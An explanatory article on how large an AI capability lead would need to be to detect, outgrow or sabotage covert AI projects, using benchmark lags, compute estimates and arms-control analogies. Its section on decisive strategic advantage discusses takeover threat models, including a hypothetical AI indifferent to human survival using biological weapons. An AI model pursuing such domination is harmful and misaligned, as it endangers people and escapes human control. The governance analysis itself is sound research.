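# How large an AI capability lead must be to neutralize covert rival projects

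## What it means to neutralize a covert AI project

A capability lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one developer's or state's systems are ahead of others' in what they can do. In proposals for international agreements limiting what AI the parties may build, such a lead serves as insurance against secret cheating. If one party cheats, the others hope to be far enough ahead that it will not matter.

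To neutralize a covert AI project is to make it harmless. A *covert project* is an effort to build advanced AI that its backers hide from the other parties to an international agreement or from the leading state. A *sanctioned project* is any AI development that such an agreement or a dominant coalition permits and oversees. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs and restrict research into better methods until developers could safely build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Other designs, such as the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, let development continue at a supervised pace.

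A prisoners' dilemma shows why a country might be tempted to run a covert AI project. In the model in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries each prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each would most like to advance while the other holds still and least like the reverse. Without monitoring, advancing is the better choice whatever the other country does, so both race. Monitoring can change that calculation, so an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out. But inspectors cannot prove that no covert project exists. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, thinks it unreasonable to expect complete confidence that no undiscovered illegal nuclear weapons exist anywhere in the world, and there is no obvious reason to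 expect better for AI. A capability lead is supposed to protect against the projects that inspection misses.

### Compute, methods and the feedback between them

Computing power, or compute, means the chips, data centers and electricity that an AI developer runs. Developers use it to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. All three uses draw on the same chips, so a developer that serves more customers has less compute left for research. Compute is a natural thing for an agreement to regulate because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them. A covert project therefore has to hide the hardware it uses.

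The other contribution comes from methods, meaning the algorithms, training recipes and data that determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips for the same reason. Methods also spread more easily than hardware. A follower can read a published technique or steal an unpublished one, so some of the leader's discoveries may help the project it is trying to stay ahead of.

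An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that would result if AI systems did the research that improves AI systems. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and how the cycle could repeat until humans were far behind. Gan models the pace of capability growth as φ(F) × (xK)^ε, where K is installed compute, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and ε sets the returns to adding more. If ε is one half, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The feedback comes from φ(F), the productivity of research when the available models have capability F. If φ rises steeply with F, each advance makes the next one come sooner. Gan assumes a steep rise in the model and does not measure it.

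People have long disagreed about whether to expect anything so abrupt. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) asked why intelligence should explode when invested money merely compounds. One participant answered that improving one's own cognitive architecture would be an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth, which looks steady from inside, would look explosive to a premodern society. This answer makes an explosion conceivable but doesn't show that it is likely. The possibility still matters a great deal for leads, because an explosion could turn a short head start into an enormous gap if the leader enters it first, while the leader's earlier advantage may count for little if the covert project does.

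### A lower bar than world domination

Bostrom's book also introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning superiority, in technology and otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what qualifies depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. It also says that domination may be much harder than destruction, because whoever dominates must be safe from present and future attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also stresses permanence, describing a point at which a leader could consolidate its advantage indefinitely.

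Writers disagree about how much superiority this takes. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that a fairly small edge in one crucial ability, such as biological warfare, may be enough if attack is easier than defense. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets a much higher bar for a decisive military advantage, requiring the AI to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that the necessary lead may be substantial and hard to get, partly because catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it.

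Much of the difference between these positions comes from how much destruction the winner is willing to cause. The AI in the biological example is indifferent to human survival, and the same essay acknowledges that an AI that cared about living people would need subtler methods and greater abilities. So would a government bound by law and afraid of retaliation. A reckless covert project might not, so it could become dangerous long before it had anything like a decisive strategic advantage.

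A leader can neutralize a covert AI project with far less than a decisive advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, considers a US national project that tries to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. It lists keeping a lead and converting that lead into a decisive advantage as separate challenges. There are three ways to neutralize a covert project without making that conversion.

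**Detecting.** The leader finds the project and gets it stopped, usually by making its host shut it down. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement begins with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. This requires convincing evidence and enough partners that refusing would hurt the host. The leader does not have to be stronger than everyone else, because most of the others are on its side.

The leader can **outgrow** the project, leaving it running, perhaps without ever learning of it, and advancing so far that whatever the project builds cannot do serious harm. Unequal growth can produce such a gap without a dramatic breakthrough. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's proposal, gives the example of two economies growing at 150 and 100 percent a year. If they start at the same size, the first is about nine times as large as the second after ten years.

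Outgrowing one hidden program is also a much smaller task than outgrowing the world. Participants in Grace's reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. The researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output. A sanctioned project starts with much of the world's AI resources, while its covert competitor has to stay small enough to hide. However, being larger may not protect the leader against a weapon that has no good defense. A leader also can't outgrow anyone while an agreement prevents it from growing.

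**Disabling** a project means that the leader itself breaks it, through sabotage, cyberattack or physical destruction, without the host's cooperation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states hold back from racing because rivals could sabotage their projects. The leader must know where the project is and have a means of reaching it, but it does not have to conquer the country. One member of the 2014 reading group, imagining a powerful AI that blocks a secret and dangerous rival, thought "interdiction" and "sabotage" were better words for the act than "war". The host may still consider it war, and if the host has nuclear weapons, the leader must keep the attack below the level that would bring retaliation.

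### The timing condition

Each of these routes takes time, during which the covert project advances. Arms-control scholars faced the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains from cheating to outweigh the consequences. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts that Iklé wanted governments to study how a violator might escape the penalty as closely as how it might escape notice. Ifft breaks verification into three questions: whether anyone can detect illegal activity, who decides that it is illegal, and what the response should be. Ifft thinks the response has probably been the weakest part in practice, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples. Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the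 Relative Silence on Verification*, also consider enforcement both harder and more important than verification for a world without nuclear weapons.

For a covert AI project these steps yield a simple inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to danger

Time to detect runs from the start of the covert work until the leader has credible evidence of it. Time to decide runs from that evidence to an authorized response, including any dispute over what the evidence means. Time to act runs from the authorization until the response has stopped the project or made it harmless. Time to danger runs from the start of the covert work until the project reaches a capability at which a response comes too late, such as the ability to start its own intelligence explosion. The *required lead* is the smallest lead at which the inequality holds.

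Gan gives a similar condition for two countries that have both paused, where the leader responds by restarting its own development. The leader stays ahead if the detection delay plus the implementation delay (or the time left in the pause, if that is shorter) is less than the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen position. Gan's point that the follower's time can shrink also applies here. If compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret effort launched later needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so a detection standard that was adequate when the treaty began can become too slow.

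Restarting the AI race in response to cheating is what Iklé called a restorative measure, one that brings back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. Iklé doubted that such measures deter much, since a cheater who is caught may end up no worse off than before the treaty. A restart does hurt the cheater in Gan's model, but only because both countries prefer mutual restraint to an open race. A restart also leaves the covert project running, so it neutralizes the project only if the leader then outgrows it.

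The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear material, has guidance on how quickly inspectors should detect diversion. According to the guidance quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components. This is too lenient by the standard used here, because detection that takes as long as conversion leaves no time to decide and act.

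Suppose a state hides a data center and would need 20 months there to automate AI research. The monitoring states, which have no AI lead over it, take 14 months to find the site, 5 to agree on what they have found and 4 to force a shutdown. That adds up to 23 months, so they are three months too late. A lead can change all four of these times.

With a large lead, they detect the project in 9 months because their AI systems can search electricity and customs records. Clearer evidence shortens the argument to 3 months. Acting takes 2 months because they have prepared a way to disable the site and no longer wait for sanctions to work. The total drops to 14 months, and they succeed with 6 months to spare unless the hidden project has been copying their methods and needs only 12 months.

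| Months (invented figures) | No lead | Large lead | Large lead, methods copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Time to decide | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Time to act | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total response | 23 | 14 | 14 |
| Time to danger | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Outcome | 3 months late | 6 months to spare | 2 months late |

A technical lead probably helps least with the middle step. Roberts observes that governments sometimes find it more convenient to dispute American evidence of a violation than to support penalties, and better AI does not change that. It could even prolong the dispute if other states distrust evidence produced by the leader's own systems. If the project is never detected, the left-hand side is infinite, and only outgrowing can work. Outgrowing delays the time to danger because stronger defenses raise the capability that the hidden project needs to do serious harm.

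The size of the required lead depends partly on how it is measured. A *calendar lead* is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A lead in *effective compute* compares each side's physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A lead can also be measured by the *capability thresholds* that the leader has crossed and the follower has not. These thresholds are levels of ability at which an actor can do new kinds of things.

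## A lead counted in months

A calendar lead is the time between the date when the leader's AI models first reached a given score on a test and the date when the follower's models matched it. For example, on November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights (the internal numbers needed to run a model) of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached the same level 64 days earlier.

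Measuring a lead in months is useful for the timing condition because the time needed for inspections and diplomacy is also measured in months. Suppose a covert project is seven months behind when the leader reaches a dangerous capability. If the project follows the same path at the same speed, the leader has seven months to find and stop it before it reaches that capability too. But published estimates of the lag for the same rivals differ several-fold, and even an exact lag doesn't measure how much stronger the leader is.

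### Current estimates

The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it measures China's lag as the time since the best US model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

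Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also lag behind closed ones. This gap has looked much like the one between US and Chinese models, because nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight while the best US models stay closed. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at four months on average between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025.

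CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier. It used a method from school testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to give each model one ability score. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than 12 times as high.

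The most recent count is Raschka's, from December 3, 2026. It uses the Progress Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Source | Period or date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
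| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best US models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | 8 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier | 93 days |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own published results make V4 Pro about as capable as US models that were two months old at the time. The blogger yaroslavvb estimates a lag of 2.2 months for the same model in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. CAISI's estimate of eight months rests partly on tests that DeepSeek did not report. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both solved 96 percent of the problems on the mathematics contest PUMaC 2024, which is too close to a perfect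 score to reveal a gap. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But its weighting still affects the result, because it counts five domains equally and the cybersecurity domain had only one test for V4 Pro, on which the model did poorly. That test counted as much as three mathematics contests together.

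Developers can also train models on questions similar to those in a public benchmark, which can raise the score faster than the underlying ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests but only 4 to 6 on the public ones. Epoch AI also thinks makers of open-weight models probably optimize harder for public benchmarks. This is a good reason to lean toward the longer estimates, although private tests may also cover different kinds of work. The lag also varies by field. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, about twice Raschka's general figure.

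Estimates of the American lead varied especially widely after Kimi K3's release in July 2026. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model "all but erased" the lead, and it beat the top US models in one set of coding tests. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks, since only the two newest US models still scored higher. Raschka counts a 95-day gap at K3's launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the newest frontier models at hacking, which may be the ability that matters most if a covert project is meant to do harm.

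Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same test, because scores jump when companies release new models. A follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can then measure the lead from the leader's model just below the follower, from the one just above, or from a smooth line through all the leader's models. scaling01 prefers the smooth line.

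The measured lag can depend heavily on which model it is counted from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. Kimi's lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5, but five counting from Gemini 3 Pro. The lag also depends on how near-ties are treated. Epoch AI's four-month figure for open-weight models treats a model as caught up when a tie can't be statistically ruled out. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

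A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, which is how Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 without any change in either model. The model's release date is debatable too. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, was already using it through Moonshot's online service on October 23, and using that date instead of the date the weights were published would make the original lag 52 days.

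Citing Stanford University's AI Index, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the top US and Chinese models and called the two countries nearly level. How many months a gap in scores represents depends on how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its own index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and models without this ability gained 6 points a year. The open-weight gap of 8 points in early 2026 is about seven months of progress at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one.

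All of these figures compare public models. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI lists unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too low. A covert project's lag is even harder to measure, because the project releases nothing and takes no public tests. The published lags describe rivals who compete openly, so at best they indicate how far behind a country's hidden project might start.

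### How much capability a month buys

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their *time horizon*, which can be used to estimate how much capability a month's lead represents. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a finding it restated in METR (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's new doubling time as 3.6 months.

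If a follower trails by L months and the time horizon doubles every D months, the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

A seven-month lag gives the leader an advantage of exactly a factor of 2 at the old doubling time and 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.85, at the new one. If the follower can do tasks that take a person ten hours, the leader could do 20-hour tasks at the old pace and 38-hour tasks at the new one. Epoch AI's longest lag, 14 months, would give a factor of 4 at the old pace and almost 15 at the new one.

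A shrinking calendar lag doesn't have to mean a shrinking advantage. The lag fell by more than half, from an average of seven months in 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) to 93 days in December 2026 (Raschka). Measured by task length, the leader's advantage would have fallen only from a factor of 2 to about 1.8. The comparison is rough because the two sources use different indexes and compare slightly different groups of models, but it shows how misleading a trend in months alone can be.

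The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. With an error of that size, the leader's time horizon would be between 3.4 and 4.5 times that of a follower seven months behind. The time horizons were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that affects leader and follower equally cancels out of the ratio between them.

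A more damaging objection is that METR's tests may overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on the work that AI does inside those companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant overstatement would cancel out, as a shared error does. But Naam also finds that the discrepancy is growing. If so, the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than on METR's tasks, and a seven-month lag corresponds to less than a 3.85-fold difference in horizon.

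No one can count on the current pace continuing, either. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks, used a sizable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

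### Thirty years of industry in three

If AI capabilities grow more each month when progress is fast, a short lead might be enough to overpower everyone else. Kokotajlo (2019) made this argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In a *soft takeoff*, AI transforms the world quickly but without a sudden jump. Kokotajlo used Paul Christiano's description of such a future as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. One reason the question mattered was that a well-intentioned leader might use its superiority to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI projects.

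In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. Kokotajlo imagines similar ratings for countries at war and guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have stood about 400 points above the entire world of around 1910. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo infers that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier, so a 30-year lead would have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage. If progress were 10 times faster, 30 years of it would take 3 years, and if it were 100 times faster, less than four months.

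Kokotajlo, who disclaims any expertise in history, calls this an argument by analogy. The weakest step is probably the division by 10 or 100, which assumes that everything that made a 30-year lead decisive, including shipyards, factories and trained crews, speeds up as much as invention does. If AI researchers work 100 times faster but factories only five times faster, a four-month lead is enough time to produce many designs but build few ships.

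The leader also has to get that far ahead. Kokotajlo argued that it could do so by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's. Even if the rest of the world innovated faster in total, the project with the most private discoveries would have access to the most ideas. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets are harder to keep in a whole economy than in a single AI project. Kokotajlo also expected spying to speed up much less than research, because people and their institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

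Kokotajlo thought it reasonably likely that the leading company would start a year ahead and that leaks and sales would cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equates those six months with an industrial-era lead of 15 to 150 years, but the stated multipliers of 10 to 100 give only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress ran at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

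### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew the argument that hoarding ideas would preserve the lead, because he had confused leads in ideas with leads in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

The review uses a simple model in which each project discovers new ideas in proportion to the number it can already use. Suppose the leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and a project working alone doubles its stock every year. The follower will have 200 ideas in a year, so the leader is 100 ideas and 12 months ahead.

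If both projects hoard all their ideas, after three years the leader has 1,600 ideas and the follower 800. The lead in ideas has grown eightfold, but the follower still needs one year to reach the leader's current total. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The lead in time stays constant under any growth law, as long as both projects follow the same one and each project's pace depends only on its own stock of ideas.

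Now suppose that 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries that the follower can also use. In the first year the leader gains 200 ideas, of which 180 are public and 20 are its own. The follower gains the same 180 and makes 10 discoveries of its own, since it has half as many ideas to work from. It ends the year with 290 ideas to the leader's 400, a level the leader had reached only about five and a half months earlier. In the car analogy, public discoveries are a strong wind that pushes both cars forward and provides most of their acceleration.

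| Year | Leader's ideas | Follower's ideas, all hoarded | Lead, all hoarded | Follower's ideas, 90% shared | Lead, 90% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 ideas, 12 months | 100 | 100 ideas, 12 months |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 ideas, 12 months | 290 | 110 ideas, 5.6 months |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 400 ideas, 12 months | 679 | 121 ideas, 2.8 months |
| 3 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 ideas, 12 months | 1,467 | 133 ideas, 1.5 months |

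With sharing, the leader's stock of secret ideas still grows, from 100 to 133, but its lead in time falls from a year to about six weeks. The lead in time depends on how much of its progress the leader produces itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company with 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage. With a 30 percent share in this example, the lead after three years is 220 ideas but only about two and a half months. Kokotajlo's guess can still be right only if such a short lead is enough by then.

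A reader of the review asked whether the ability to win might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and admitted that the model was rough. The answer probably depends on how the leader plans to use its lead. If a handful of secret inventions would make a decisive weapon, the leader is better off with 133 private ideas than with 100. If strength depends on the ratio between the two sides, the leader's advantage has shrunk from 100 percent more ideas than the follower to 9 percent more. If the leader needs time to find and stop a covert project, it has lost most of that time.

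The example also shows a weakness in measured lags. The table, like the published estimates, counts the months since the leader was where the follower is now. The timing condition depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The two are equal when all discoveries are kept secret. When 90 percent are shared, the follower starts a year behind by the first measure but needs only about seven months to reach 200 ideas, because it can use the discoveries made public during those months.

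METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

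Suppose a leader has moved at double speed for the past seven months, and a follower has just reached the point where those months began. If the follower's own AI now gives it the same boost, it will need seven months to reach the leader's current position. If it stays at the old speed, it will need 14 months, or between 9 and 21 if we use METR's range of speedups instead of doubling. A published lag of seven months is compatible with all of these catch-up times.

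If the sanctioned project publishes its methods, perhaps so that partner states can check them, a covert project can use them too, and the leader's calendar lead will tend to shrink even if nobody steals anything. But the toy model assumes that both sides turn ideas into progress equally well. A hidden project with a small fraction of the leader's chips would be slower, so a lag measured between open competitors would understate how long it needs to catch up.

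## A lead counted in effective compute

Unlike a calendar lead, a lead in effective compute can describe a project that releases no models, as long as someone can estimate how many chips it has and how good its methods are. It also accounts for a covert project having far fewer chips than the companies used to measure the published lags.

If a new training method reaches the same capability with a third of the computation, a developer that adopts it can train as good a model as three times its chips would have produced with the old method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) writes the relationship as

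effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

A leader with ten times the follower's chips and methods twice as efficient is therefore 20 times ahead.

Physical computing power is the easier factor to estimate. Analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. If a company keeps its chip counts private, analysts can estimate its computing power from its electricity supply. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100e.

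Nobody can count the efficiency of methods directly, so researchers infer it from finished models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the equation

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability score, F is the number of arithmetic operations in its training, and k is how much capability rises with extra compute. The remaining term, b, is the part of the score that compute doesn't explain, and it represents the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since models in one generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain without better methods, a developer would have needed about six times as much compute (exp(0.297/0.168)).

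The compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but this estimate depends heavily on which models are used to determine k. Using LLaMA 2 gives a fourfold fall, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives a 20-fold fall. The full range of uncertainty runs from no progress to a 50-fold fall.

### From a ratio to a number of years

Suppose the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and better methods multiply the follower's effective compute by g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

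years = log(R) / log(g)

A covert project with a hundredth of the leader's compute, equally good methods and no way to get more chips can reach the leader's current capability only by improving its methods. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, this takes log(100)/log(3), or about 4.2 years. If they cut it tenfold a year, it takes 2 years. Because the time depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, miscounting the project's chips changes the estimate relatively little. At the tenfold rate, a project with a thousandth of the leader's compute would need only one more year.

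A covert project that reaches a dangerous capability two years after the leader is still dangerous, even though the leader will normally have advanced further by then. The lead removes that danger only if the leader has used the two years to find the project or to build defenses.

### How fast methods improve

The standard estimate of algorithmic progress used to be about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put it between threefold and fourfold. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

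A covert project may progress faster than this, because it is trying to match a capability that already exists. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the training compute needed to do that falls. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached the level with less training compute than any before them. The weighted average across levels is a 60-fold fall per year, and the median is 16-fold. The essay's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

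Trend lines fitted to so few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, used about a fifth of the training compute and came out a month later. At that pace, methods would improve 244-million-fold in a year. The median is less sensitive to such outliers, and in the discussion below the original post of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, excluding the suspect models gave rates of 16- to 26-fold a year at several capability levels. Critics also pointed out that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models may need less training compute because they use more for every answer. A rate of 16- or 20-fold a year seems more believable than 60-fold.

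Followers can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, a method loosely called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which a follower does not have to supply. The leader has no stronger model to learn from. If it stops offering its best models to the public, the catch-up rate will probably fall toward the rate at the frontier.

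| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Time to catch up from a hundredth | Time to catch up from a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end for both Epoch AI and MIRI | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Older estimates | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 20-fold | MIRI's overall guess | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
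| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

### Training, experiments and use

A project splits its compute among several jobs, and a rival can be close on one and far behind on another. The final training run is the easiest to match. Epoch AI says that a lab with a million H100 equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, so a few tens of thousands of H100 equivalents would be enough for one run.

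Working out how to do the final training run takes much more compute than the run itself. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments, partly because developers have to test whether an idea still works in a larger model. A covert project could skip some of this by copying the leader's recipe. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that follow the frontier, still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold across a broad range of abilities.

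The compute a project has for running finished models determines how many copies it can put to work, whether as researchers or as hackers. Chips that are poor at training models can be good at running them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip with limited arithmetic speed but very fast memory. These chips count as only 224,000 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving models. Measuring in H100e may therefore understate the serving capacity of this part of China's stock almost sevenfold.

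Epoch AI's research listing, *Our latest work*, reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its general computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Suppose a leader's capacity grows at these rates, while a covert project starts with a hundredth of the leader's compute and adds no chips. After two years, the project has about 1/700 of the leader's general computing capacity and 1/2,100 of its capacity to run agents. By then, at the tenfold rate, the project could train a model as good as the leader's best from two years earlier, but it could run far fewer copies than the leader could.

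### The American lead over China

ChinaTalk puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This figure is the sum of legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing rented abroad. A separate estimate based on how much compute Chinese AI models need was nearly the same. ChinaTalk uses a world total of 20 million. If the United States had access to all the rest, its advantage would be about six to one, with a range from three to one to ten to one.

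More than a third of the Chinese total is rented abroad, and foreign governments might be able to cut it off. Without it, the ratio would be about ten to one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, projected a smaller gap for the end of 2025 in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, with 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China. But this projection counts chips, and the American ones are more powerful on average.

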